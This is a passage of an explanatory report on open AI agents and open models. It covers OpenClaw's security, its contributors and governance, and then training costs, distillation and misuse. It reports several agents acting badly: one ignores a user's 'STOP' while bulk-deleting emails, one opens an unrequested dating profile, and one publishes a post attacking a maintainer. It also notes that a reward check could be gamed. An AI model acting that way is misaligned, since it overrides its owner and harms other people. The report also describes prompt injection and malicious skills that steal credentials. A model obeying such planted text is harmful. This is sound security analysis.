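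A provider's refusal is only a partial safeguard, because a government can look for another supplier or punish the company. After Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's demands, the Department of Defense designated it a "supply-chain risk", and a court order in March blocked the blacklisting, according to PPC Land. A company in a country without independent courts would have had less protection. Still, Anthropic could refuse only because it controlled the model. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up that control and can no longer use it to protect people from their own government.

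## Outside contributors and the security of open agents

When developers publish an agent framework's code, they lose control over how people use it, but anyone can help improve it. Advocates of wide access assume that this help makes AI better and safer. OpenClaw is a demanding test of that assumption, because hundreds of people have contributed code to it and researchers have published hundreds of security flaws in it.

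### What contributors do

The simplest contribution is a report that something doesn't work. People who can program may also send a pull request, a proposed change to the code that a maintainer can accept into the official version or reject. Others write skills, translate documentation or answer beginners' questions. Maintainers look after the whole project by sorting reports, checking changes and publishing new versions. Steinberger wrote in a post about security on OpenClaw's blog that most of the project's maintainers have day jobs elsewhere.

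Willison (2026) noted in mid-February that OpenClaw had reached 10,000 commits, or saved changes, from 600 contributors in less than three months. By 26 August it had more than 80,000 commits, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. Before version 2.0, the project published 106 releases in 230 days, about one every two days. OpenClaw credits version 2.0 to 933 contributors, 569 of them contributing for the first time.

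Vincent Koc, OpenClaw's chief architect, told GitHub that "a good proportion" of the first-time pull requests that maintainers merged came from people who weren't developers. They used an agent to write a change that solved a problem of their own, then finished the work with a maintainer's help. Open agents can therefore let more people develop AI software as well as use it. Outsiders have also made OpenClaw useful in more places. It works with fifteen messaging platforms, and Chinese developers have adapted it to DeepSeek's models and to messaging apps popular in China.

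### More code than people can read

The usual argument that open code is safer relies on having many reviewers. Suppose each competent reader has a 5% chance of noticing a particular flaw, and the readers work independently. The chance that they all miss it is 60% with ten readers and 8% with fifty. The benefit therefore depends on how many people read each piece of code, and AI has increased the amount of code much faster than the number of people who can check it.

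Version 2.0 of OpenClaw contained more than 16,000 pull requests, roughly half of all the project had ever merged. That is about 330 a day over the seven weeks since the previous release. Reading each one for ten minutes would take 55 hours a day, the full working time of seven people. Josh Lehman, a maintainer, told GitHub that some contributors ran "automated software factories" that searched the project for problems and sent hundreds of pull requests. Steinberger calls such submissions "prompt requests".

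Maintainers now ask contributors for screenshots, tests and the record of their conversation with the agent, which show whether a person thought about the change. They also use AI tools to review AI-written code. This adds a check, but if similar models write and review the code, they may overlook the same flaws. A contributor's reputation has become less useful because some people copied others' pull requests to collect badges for merged work, which maintainers had treated as a sign of trustworthiness.

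Security reports have also flooded in. Steinberger counted 1,309 between 10 January and 30 April 2026, about twelve a day. Maintainers published 535 of them as genuine and closed 746 as invalid. They closed 87% of the 109 reports that claimed a critical flaw. One type of invalid report listed the agent's ability to run commands as a flaw, though the agent is designed to run them. In January, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for finding bugs because worthless reports had caused them so much trouble.

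OpenClaw's maintainers wrote a document that defines what counts as a security flaw so they can reject bad reports quickly. This also means that they decide which dangers count. OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per agent, so if an owner shares an agent with someone who misuses its tools, the maintainers regard the misuse as an expected result of sharing. The 746 rejected reports may therefore include some real dangers that the project doesn't consider its responsibility.

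Open agents can also burden other projects. Willison (2026) describes a pull request to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, from an account apparently run by an OpenClaw agent. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. The agent then published a blog post attacking him.

### Who controls OpenClaw

Steinberger's move to OpenAI in February 2026 raised doubts about who would run the project. In his announcement on steipete, he said that OpenClaw could have become a huge company, but that building one didn't appeal to him after 13 years of running another. OpenAI already sponsored the project. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenClaw would live in a foundation and that OpenAI would continue to support it, according to *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026). Kilo's *OpenClaw founder to OpenAI...now what?*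 asked whether a project supported by OpenAI was independent of it, and reported that some Reddit users had started calling OpenClaw "ClosedClaw".

The OpenClaw Foundation is now an American non-profit with a full-time staff, initially of ten people. In its announcement, OpenClaw names the University of Michigan as the largest donor and OpenAI as another major one. OpenAI doesn't own OpenClaw, but it also provides computing for the project's AI models and a tool that looks for security flaws. The foundation promises to keep OpenClaw independent and under the MIT licence, but it also says that Steinberger "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones", while leading a team at OpenAI.

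So far, the software doesn't seem to favour OpenAI. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, reports that the new setup program looks for any AI access the user already has, including Claude accounts and models on the user's own machine. A change that favoured OpenAI would be easy to notice, because anyone can read the code and compare versions.

If OpenAI withdrew its support, the MIT licence would let people keep using, changing and selling every version already published. Another group could develop its own separate copy, known as a fork. The foundation could put later versions under a different licence, but it couldn't take back the existing ones, which protects users much better than a company's promise.

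The licence doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep working on the code, though. A fork would need maintainers who could handle thousands of changes and repair new flaws quickly, and it would have to pay for the AI tools that help them. The licence also doesn't cover services that someone has to run, such as ClawHub, OpenClaw's collection of skills. An abandoned agent is more dangerous than an abandoned word processor, because it keeps its access to the owner's accounts while its known flaws go unrepaired. OpenClaw is less likely to be abandoned because it has several sponsors. Red Hat employs a core maintainer, and Tencent has assigned full-time ones.

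### Prompt injection and broad permissions

An agent can cause harm even if its code has no faults. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in an email or a web page, and the agent may follow them. An ordinary mail program only displays a message, but a language model receives the message and the user's request as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell which instructions it should follow. Krebs on Security (2026) describes agents as blurring the line between data and code.

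The damage an attacker can do depends on the agent's permissions. If an agent can only read one folder and reply to its owner, the likely result is a misleading answer. If it can also send mail, run commands and use saved passwords, an attacker may be able to steal or delete the owner's files. Shea-Blymyer, a researcher interviewed by Fortune (2026), called this the "fundamental tension" in such systems, because the access that makes an agent interesting also makes it dangerous.

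An agent's resistance to attack depends heavily on the model it uses. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw with six models in 47 attack scenarios, including malicious text in documents and attempts to reach files outside a permitted folder. The agent resisted 17% of the attacks with the weakest model and 83% with the strongest. A user who switches to a cheaper model may therefore lose protection without noticing, even though the framework and its settings stay the same.

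Shan and colleagues then added a layer that checked each tool call and asked a person to approve risky ones. The highest score rose from 83% to 92%, but the lowest rose only from 17% to 19%. Attempts to leave the permitted folder were the hardest to stop. In the tests without the layer, they recorded these attempts but didn't block them, so the results show how often a model refused, not how well a properly configured sandbox would work.

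Other open agents have similar weaknesses. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw and three related projects: IronClaw, which prioritizes security; Nanobot, which keeps its code short; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's protective wrapper around OpenClaw. All four mix trusted and untrusted text in the same prompt. They also give the code that controls access to files the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who gets past one may get past both.

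Pirch and colleagues suggest treating the model the way an operating system treats an untrusted user. A separate program with higher privileges would control what the model may open or run, whatever the prompt contains. They conclude that well-known techniques of this kind could fix many of the flaws, but that some agent abilities are insecure by design. For example, an agent that must read strangers' emails and act on them can't ignore everything strangers write.

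### The study of 470 advisories

A security advisory describes a flaw and usually how to repair it. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) first posted *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* in March and extended it in April to cover the 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April. They sorted the flaws by the part of the system where each one occurs and the stage of an attack at which someone could exploit it.

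Five of their six stages come from an existing catalogue of attacks on computers: getting in, running commands, stealing credentials, gaining further privileges and doing the final damage. They added the other, context manipulation, in which the attacker changes what the model reads to make it request a harmful action. The framework's rules may not catch this, because the resulting tool call can look exactly like one the owner wanted.

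The table shows where the advisories fell and the main repair the study recommends for each part.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share | Main recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% | Connect only to approved addresses |
| Links to messaging apps | 119 | 25.3% | Identify senders by permanent account numbers |
| Rules for commands | 77 | 16.4% | Judge what a command will do, not how it is written |
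| Passing tool calls to tools | 69 | 14.7% | Check each request at a point that sees its whole path |
| Sandbox | 39 | 8.3% | Check its settings before starting it |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% | Review and digitally sign them |
| Text in the prompt | 11 | 2.3% | Label each piece of text with its origin |
| Other parts | 6 | 1.3% | None specific |

The gateway had the most serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 high. It connects all the other parts, so an attacker who controls it can reach everything else.

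The flaws in the links to messaging apps show a weakness in the many-reviewers argument. Different programmers wrote the links, and each link had its own check for whether a sender was on the owner's list. Thirteen advisories describe links that relied on details a sender could change, such as a display name. For Telegram, an automated test even confirmed that matching by username worked, because the programmers considered it a feature. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single shared check would have prevented all thirteen flaws. Many contributors had made the same mistake, and reviewers who shared their assumption were unlikely to notice it.

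The study also found that programmers wrote each part of OpenClaw as if the other parts would send it only safe requests, and that no single check followed a request from beginning to end. As a result, an attacker could combine three flaws that each seemed limited and run commands on the owner's computer without logging in. OpenClaw's developers have fixed those flaws, but fixing flaws one at a time won't prevent new combinations. The study's broadest recommendation is to apply a common set of rules to every request that passes between parts.

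Prompt injection is more than a minor problem, even though only 11 advisories concern the text in the prompt. Advisories mostly record faults that a programmer can find and repair in particular lines of code, while prompt injection also exploits the way language models work. Programmers can still reduce the risk, as OpenClaw did after one advisory by labelling messages from other agents so that the model no longer receives them as if the user had typed them. The study recommends similar labels for all text in the prompt, and permissions that depend on where an instruction came from.

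### Skills from strangers

Skills let people without programming experience share what they know, but they also let strangers put instructions directly into an agent's prompt. United Nations University reported that the community had published more than 13,700 skills on ClawHub. In OpenClaw, the model treats a skill's instructions as coming from the owner, so an attacker who writes a malicious skill doesn't need to disguise the instructions as data.

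*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) brings together studies and incidents from several marketplaces. One scan of 42,447 skills found at least one security weakness in 26.1% of them. Many of these could be careless mistakes, but in February 2026 attackers compromised at least 1,184 skills in a large community marketplace to steal passwords and other credentials. Another campaign in July reached more than 1.7 million installations before defenders disrupted it.

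Li and colleagues blame the design of skills as well as the lack of checks. A user typically approves a skill once, and it keeps its permissions indefinitely. The author doesn't have to give a binding list of the files and services the skill needs, so neither the user nor a scanning program can easily tell whether it is doing more than it should. Large community marketplaces don't require a security review before publication. Hermes Agent uses the same skill format, so it inherits these weaknesses.

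Permission checks on commands can't catch every malicious skill. Suwansathit and colleagues describe one that claimed to provide financial data and told users to install an extra program, which was malware. The agent passed on the instructions and the user installed the program, so OpenClaw's rules for commands never applied. Stopping such a skill requires checking it before it reaches the user.

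Steinberger announced that OpenClaw was partnering on skill security with VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. But automatic scanning also creates work. In one month, ClawHub's team closed more than 700 moderation issues, of which about 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious. Scanners are also poorly suited to instructions in ordinary language, because the same sentence can be helpful in one skill and harmful in another.

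### Users who can't judge the risk

In early 2026 an OpenClaw maintainer known as Shadow warned on Discord that the project was "far too dangerous" for anyone who couldn't use a command line. This warning is hard to reconcile with the project's promise to be open to everyone. In his post about joining OpenAI, Steinberger said that an agent for non-technical people would need much more thought about safety.

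Version 2.0 made OpenClaw easier to install and in some ways safer. Pogorelec notes that the setup program now stops an installation that would let anyone on the network connect without logging in. But OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* confirms that the risky defaults remain, with the sandbox off and no prompts before commands. Companies can turn on stricter settings and use two built-in commands to check them. Version 2.0 also lets several people share an agent's work, with controls over who can read or take part, but its developers warn that these controls aren't a security boundary.

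The maintainers told GitHub that tightening the default restrictions on the agent's workspace drew complaints from users, while loosening them risked security incidents. Maintainers of an open project hear a lot from people who want fewer restrictions, because those people notice a blocked task immediately, while people who would benefit from a safer default may not realise it until something goes wrong.

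Agents can cause accidents without an attacker. Willison reproduces messages from a user who had asked an agent to check an inbox and make suggestions. The agent began deleting old emails in bulk and continued while the user typed "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The model receives such an order as just more text, so a dependable stop button has to be in the framework, which can end the loop whatever the model writes next.

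In another case that February, a computer science student let an OpenClaw agent explore websites made for agents. The student later found that it had created a profile on a dating site, MoltMatch, and was screening possible matches. The student hadn't asked for this and said the profile didn't describe them authentically. Reporters who examined popular profiles on the site found at least one that used a model's photographs without her consent, so the risks aren't limited to owners, who can choose to accept them.

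In March 2026 Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw on office computers at government agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing dangers such as leaks and unauthorised deletion of data. Meanwhile, local governments in several Chinese technology and manufacturing centres were offering support to businesses that built on it. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* advised running OpenClaw only in a disposable sandbox with no sensitive data. Sophos sells security products, and its advice would rule out most of what people want a personal assistant to do, but it is a sensible precaution for someone who is only trying the software.

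Steinberger thinks critics often exaggerate OpenClaw's risks by testing it in unusually dangerous conditions. In *Agents of Chaos*, a paper from February, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger objects that the researchers switched off safeguards, gave the agents broad access to commands and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users would get. His objection about safeguards is reasonable, but OpenClaw's defaults give new users part of that dangerous setup.

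### Whether openness made OpenClaw safer

Steinberger argues that OpenClaw became safer quickly because its code was open. Outsiders found many of the flaws, and companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Tencent and Atlassian helped with repairs, testing or advice. Suwansathit and colleagues could trace the causes of the flaws only because they could compare the code before and after each repair. Their paper is an example of the independent scrutiny that advocates of openness hope for.

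The dates of the advisories give some support to Steinberger's claim that fewer reports are coming in. OpenClaw's advisories appeared at about 4 a day in the first half of February, 12 a day in the second half, and 5 a day from March to mid-April. Fewer reports could mean that fewer flaws remained, that researchers had moved on, or that maintainers had become stricter about what counted. Even a complete list of known flaws can't show how many are left to find.

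Openness also didn't prevent the flaws from reaching users. OpenClaw had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of interest, within weeks of becoming popular, before it had a mature process for handling security reports. Attackers can also study public code and fixes, and a fix protects only the people who install it. Open code let outsiders help, but much of the improvement came from paid staff, company support and better procedures. A small open project that attracts less attention may have none of these.

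Closed agents have some advantages that don't depend on secrecy. As with a closed model, the company can repair a flaw for every customer at once, and it can control which tools the agent uses. Pirch and colleagues say that hosted assistants usually have more tightly controlled environments and privileges than agents like OpenClaw, although they didn't test any hosted assistants. OpenAI's former plugins for ChatGPT, which did some of the work that skills do now, had to pass automated and human review before publication, and they ran on the plugin provider's servers rather than the user's computer. But they were harder to write than skills and could do less, and OpenAI closed the system in April 2024 after few people adopted it.

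Being closed doesn't guarantee these protections. Li and colleagues point out that the same skill runs in a sandbox when a customer uses Claude through Anthropic's API, but can have all of the user's privileges in Claude Code. Anthropic has since added optional isolation to Claude Code. Closed agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, because their models too read instructions and outside text together. A company can fix a flaw on its own servers without telling anyone, so OpenClaw's 470 public advisories don't prove that it has more flaws than its closed rivals.

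An agent's security seems to depend more on where it runs, what it can reach and who checks its skills than on whether its code is public. The MIT licence would allow a company to host OpenClaw with the sandbox on, strict permissions and a short list of reviewed skills. A beginner would probably be safer with such a service than with a default installation at home, but would again depend on a provider.

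## How open models are trained and who pays

When a free agent framework runs on a closed model, the model's provider can still raise the price or close users' accounts. This is one reason for supporters of open agents to train models too. Nous Research, for example, trains its own models and publishes their weights. How much independence this brings depends on which parts of training a small laboratory can afford.

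### The three stages of training

Pretraining comes first and usually costs the most. The model learns to predict the next token from trillions of tokens of text, largely from web pages. Engineers estimate the work with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens in training. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ operations. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

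The second stage is fine-tuning on examples. The developer collects requests paired with good responses, which may include tool calls, and trains the model to produce those responses. The algorithm is much the same as in the first stage, but the examples are far fewer and more carefully chosen.

In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a program or another model scores each attempt. The algorithm then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. This requires a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, but nobody has to write one out. Code is easy to score by running tests, but it is hard to score how tactful a letter to an insurer is.

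### Agent records as training data

An agent's ordinary work produces examples for the second stage. Nous Research's *Trajectory Format* describes an option in Hermes that saves each conversation as a line in a file. Each line holds the user's request, the model's reasoning, every tool call with its result, and the final answer. In the sample record, a user asks which version of Python is installed. The model reasons that it should run a command, calls the terminal, receives "Python 3.11.6" and reports it. A developer can train another model to produce the same reasoning and calls given the same request. Hermes can also generate thousands of such records in parallel from a list of tasks.

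Hermes has an option, off by default, to save completed conversations in one file and failed or interrupted ones in another. But a completed conversation can still contain a mistake. If the shopkeeper's agent had filed the uncorrected invoice and reported success, its record would probably have gone into the file of completed conversations. The record would also have included the printer's emails, so an owner who shares records may be sharing other people's private mail.

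Reinforcement learning needs a better test of success. Atropos is Nous Research's open-source system for this stage, and the company's *Environments, Benchmarks & Data Generation* explains how Hermes connects to it. The developer writes an "environment", which is a set of tasks and a function that scores the result. Hermes runs its usual loop in a sandbox, which the scoring function then inspects. In one example, the agent gets 1 point if the code passes its tests, half a point if the agent only created the expected file, and otherwise nothing. Atropos gathers the scored attempts and passes them on for training.

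For the invoice task, the function could check that the corrected PDF is in the March folder. Designing such checks takes care, because training strengthens any behavior that earns points. In the example above, a model could learn to earn half a point by writing any text into a file with the right name.

Even this pipeline can depend on a provider. Nous Research's *RL Training* describes a version in which an outside service called Tinker holds and updates the weights. The September 2026 index of Nous Research's documentation still lists pages on saving and mass-producing records but none on reinforcement learning, so Nous may have moved or dropped that part.

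### NousCoder-14B

Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* gives enough detail for others to repeat a complete run of reinforcement learning. Training started from Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, and used 24,000 problems from programming competitions. The model wrote eight programs for each problem, and separate machines ran every program against the problem's tests, often hundreds of them. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and −1 if it gave a wrong answer, ran for more than 15 seconds or used more than 4 gigabytes of memory.

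The algorithm compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − mean(*R*)) / std(*R*)

*Rᵢ* is the reward for attempt *i*, and *Aᵢ* sets how strongly the algorithm encourages or discourages it. Suppose two of the eight programs pass. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so *A* is +1.73 for each correct program and −0.58 for each incorrect one. A rare success therefore counts for more than a common failure. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Qwen3-14B already solved about 10,000 of the 24,000 problems every time, so a developer could leave those out and save computation.

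The training took four days on 48 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The model's first-attempt success rate on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 454 newer problems, rose from 60.79% to 67.87%, a gain of about 32 problems.

That score depends on how much the model is allowed to write. The trained model scored 63.35% with a limit of about 40,000 tokens and 67.87% with a limit of about 80,000. Nous Research lists identical scores for the original Qwen model at both limits, which suggests that nobody tested it separately at the higher one. Some of the gain may therefore come from the higher limit. Given eight attempts at each problem, Qwen solved 75.11% and the trained model solved 78.41%. Training thus did more to make the model reliable on problems it could sometimes solve than to help it solve new ones.

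Two cloud companies, Modal and Lambda, donated credits for the work. At an assumed price of $4 per hour for a B200, the final run would cost about $18,000, which a university department or a small company could afford. The next improvement may be harder to achieve by spending more money. The developer, a former competitive programmer, estimates that the 24,000 problems already make up a large part of all the usable problems available. As a teenager, the developer improved by a similar amount in two years with only about 1,000 problems.

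### Hermes 4 and its base models

Nous Research relied on fine-tuning for its general-purpose models. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of three models trained on about five million examples, most of them newly written by other models. A program turns a passage from the web into another kind of text, for example by turning a Wikipedia article into a rap song. One model writes an instruction based on the new text, another answers it, and a third grades the answer. The program discards answers that keep failing. The grader never has the same weights as the model that wrote the answer, because models tend to favour their own work.

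For reasoning tasks, Teknium and colleagues had models make many attempts and kept the attempts that passed one of roughly a thousand automatic checks in Atropos. Fine-tuning on these attempts is simpler than reinforcement learning, but the model learns nothing from the failed ones.

Training the largest Hermes 4 model took 71,616 B200-hours, or about 16 days on 192 chips. It began as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had published thirteen months earlier. The smallest, like NousCoder, began as a Qwen model. A lab with a couple of hundred chips can change how a very large model reasons and responds, but it has to wait for a richer company to publish the next base model.

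### What a fully open model costs

The American non-profit Ai2 trained Olmo 3 from scratch, without using another model's weights. It published the training data, the code and copies of the model from every stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The first and longest stage of training the 32-billion-parameter version used 5.5 trillion tokens, chosen from a pool of 9 trillion that Ai2 also released. That stage took about 45 days on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Two further stages, one focused on mathematics and code and the other on long documents, took another two and a half days. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took nine more days.

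The table compares the final training runs. The costs are based on assumed prices of $2 per hour for an H100, the figure Ettinger and colleagues use, and $4 per hour for the newer chips.

| Model | Starting point | Chips and time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NousCoder-14B | Qwen3-14B | 48 B200s, 4 days | $18,000 |
| Hermes 4 405B | Llama 3.1 405B | 192 B200s, 16 days | $290,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B | None | Up to 1,024 H100s, 56 days | $2.75 million |
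| Marin 535B | None | 792 GB200s, about 3 months | $7 million |

Olmo's figures also give a rough idea of what it cost to pretrain the model NousCoder was built on. Ettinger and colleagues report that Qwen 3's 32-billion-parameter model used about six times as many training tokens as Olmo 3, or around 35 trillion. If the 14-billion version used as many, its pretraining would have cost between $5 million and $6 million at Olmo's speed and price, about 300 times the cost of NousCoder's four days of training.

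The cost of a final training run excludes the experiments that came before it. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a project's computing. If that share applied to Olmo 3, computing for the whole project would have cost about $15 million, before salaries. Ai2 sees this as an argument for openness, since other laboratories that can read the results don't have to repeat the experiments.

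Olmo 3 does well for its size. The improved 3.1 version scored 78.1% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 70.9% for Qwen 3 32B. It scored lower than Qwen on programming (83.3% against 90.2%) and on graduate-level science questions (57.5% against 67.3%). Both models are small by current standards.

Marin, a project that began at Stanford, is attempting a larger training run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes it as the largest that outsiders have been able to follow live. The model has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion for each token. The team publicly predicted its score on a standard test before pretraining was due to end on 1 December, so anyone can check whether the method works as expected. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the computing at 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, close to what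 the formula gives for 18.75 trillion tokens. The team first trained four smaller models, using about 1% of the final computing. In doing so, it found a fault that could have ruined the main run and corrected it in time.

### Training over the internet

Supporters of open AI also propose matching the large companies by pooling computers that belong to many people. The obstacle is communication between those computers. In ordinary training, thousands of chips each process part of the text and then combine their updates to the weights after every step. For a model with 72 billion parameters, a full update is about 144 gigabytes. Uploading it at 100 megabits per second would take 3.2 hours, so the uploads for a run of 100,000 steps would take 36 years.

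Sharing updates less often and compressing them makes the exchange manageable. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes a technique called DiLoCo, in which participants make bigger updates and allow their copies to drift slightly out of step. If each works alone for 500 steps before sharing the total change, the 100,000 steps require only 200 exchanges. DeMo, a method that Nous Research published in November 2024, compresses each update by sending only the parts that matter most. If that is 1% of the data, each upload takes about two minutes and all 200 take less than seven hours. The model loses some quality because the copies learn different things between exchanges and the compressed updates omit detail.

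Nous Research built its Psyche network around this approach and opened it in May 2025. Psyche's first large model, Consilience, has 40 billion parameters. An earlier rival, INTELLECT-1, had 10 billion and was trained on a trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a 72-billion-parameter run, the largest of its kind as of March 2026. Psyche and INTELLECT-1 accepted only approved participants, but anyone could join Covenant, so its software had to guard against useless or harmful updates that strangers might send.

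Training that is open to anyone still requires powerful hardware. It normally takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or more than a terabyte for a model of this size. If each participant holds a full copy, each needs a server with several data-centre chips rather than a laptop.

Covenant performed about as well as models of similar size trained in conventional data centres, including Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. That is an achievement for training over ordinary internet connections, but LLaMA 2 was more than two years old by then, a much longer lag than the best open models have.

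The gap in computing is also wide. Training a model with 72 billion parameters takes about 4 × 10²³ operations per trillion tokens, roughly a sixth of the total for Marin, itself an academic project. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that decentralized training has grown about twentyfold a year and could technically work at the frontier, but that such projects are unlikely to gather enough computing to get there this decade. Early growth is easy because a few dozen more servers can double the size of a project, but later growth requires thousands of owners to contribute expensive chips that they could rent out instead.

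Large companies benefit from the same methods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that Google and OpenAI have already trained frontier models across several data centres. Any technique that reduces communication lets them combine more of the chips they own. Pooling may still help keep medium-sized models in production when no company wants to pay for them, and no single owner could stop a pooled training run.

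### Distillation

Distillation is a cheaper way to catch up. The developer sends many prompts to a strong model (the teacher), saves its answers, and fine-tunes a weaker model (the student) on them. With access to the teacher's weights, the developer can also train the student to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, which provides more information than the one token the teacher picked. Customers of a closed model usually can't do this because they see only the text.

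Olmo 3's test results include an example of the effect, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model that DeepSeek trained on answers from its own much larger reasoning model, R1. On the 2024 AIME math exam, this distilled version scored 70.3%, against 15.7% for the version that Alibaba had fine-tuned itself. On PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, the distilled version scored slightly lower than Alibaba's, at 26.7% against 28.0%. It seems to have learned R1's way of working through problems without gaining knowledge that its own pretraining lacked.

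Open projects use the technique too. Teknium and colleagues took some of the reasoning in Hermes 4's training data from R1, whose licence allows it. The sample commands in Nous Research's guide to environments generate training records with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic. Anthropic's terms restrict the use of its models to build competitors, so a developer who trained a rival model on such records could breach those terms.

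The US government should treat distillation as a normal technique, as the July 2026 letter requests. Companies routinely distil their own large models into small ones, and a general ban would have prevented Hermes 4 from being built. The dispute with China is mainly about a separate question, whether a company may distil a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks. It is uncertain how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes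 an unnamed US official who said Washington sees it as the main reason, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The second view fits the evidence better. Distillation can't replace pretraining, which these companies pay for themselves, and the student model in the AIME example already had a strong base. But the companies are at a disadvantage in computing. Epoch AI calculates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI emphasises that laboratories with little computing can use it more efficiently. Training on a stronger model's answers is one way to do this, because it spares the student much of the trial and error that the teacher needed.

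If distillation explains a large part of the progress, open models are less independent than they look. NousCoder depends on Qwen, and Qwen may depend partly on American closed models. Closed providers that learned to block distillation could slow down open models as well as their direct competitors. They would also have a reasonable complaint, since they pay for discoveries that others copy at a fraction of the cost. Open developers can reply that the closed laboratories also trained on the writing of millions of people without asking them.

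### The sponsors and their reasons

Much of the money for open models comes from organisations with goals other than openness. Nvidia, which sells more chips when open models spread, contributed $77 million of the $152 million in a five-year programme that supports Ai2, and the US National Science Foundation provided the rest. The family foundation of Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, donated the computing for Marin. Alibaba rents out computing through its cloud business, and Moonshot sells subscriptions and API access, so both advertise a paid service by releasing free weights. Nous Research has raised venture capital, and VentureBeat's *Nous Research's NousCoder-14B is an open source coding model* names the cryptocurrency investor Paradigm as the company's backer.

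Governments also pay for some of the hardware. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a model with about a trillion parameters on publicly funded European computers, which engineers had previously thought unfeasible. Whether a model trained on a public machine is made public depends on the conditions the government attaches when it gives the developer computing time.

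Ai2's experience in 2026 shows how quickly support can shift. Its main funder is a $3.1 billion foundation created on the instructions of Paul Allen, Microsoft's late co-founder. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported in March that the foundation was replacing Ai2's annual budget with grants for individual proposals. People familiar with the change expected the grants to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. By May, at least ten people had left Ai2 for Microsoft, including its former chief executive and the core of the Olmo team, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its superintelligence team*. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit".

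Two months later, Microsoft published the letter in favour of open weights. Microsoft can consistently support open-weight models while hiring the people who made fully open ones. But its general support for openness did not help keep the best-known fully open project together.

Ai2 says its mission hasn't changed, and it brought a new computing cluster online in May. The $152 million comes to about $30 million a year, enough for roughly two projects on the scale of Olmo 3 if Ai2 spent it all on computing. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, released on 30 November, describes language models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, designed so that researchers with modest equipment can study how models learn. They are valuable for that, but an agent running on a model of that size is unlikely to complete a 50-step task.

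Commercial releases have a different weakness, because a company may stop making them once it succeeds. A company that is behind gains attention and customers by giving away its weights, but if it took the lead, it could earn more by keeping them, at least for a while. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for some weeks before it published the weights, and only its own interest keeps it from extending that delay. Nvidia's motive looks more durable, because the company gains from almost any model that runs on its chips. That motive would weaken if most buyers of open models moved to other companies' chips.

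If a sponsor stops supporting new models, users' options depend on how much the developer has published. With Olmo 3's data, code and records, another group could repeat the final run for a few million dollars and then try to improve on it. Moonshot has released no such recipe for Kimi K3. If it stopped publishing, others could keep fine-tuning the last version, but to replace it they would have to pay for pretraining and work out most of the method themselves.

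## Misuse of models that cannot be recalled

Kimi K3 would remain available even if Moonshot stopped publishing models. This permanence also helps people who want to use a model for harm, and it is the main reason many researchers oppose releasing the weights of the most capable models.

### The case against release

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in an open-weight model can ask download sites to take the files down, but it can't recall the copies people already have. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

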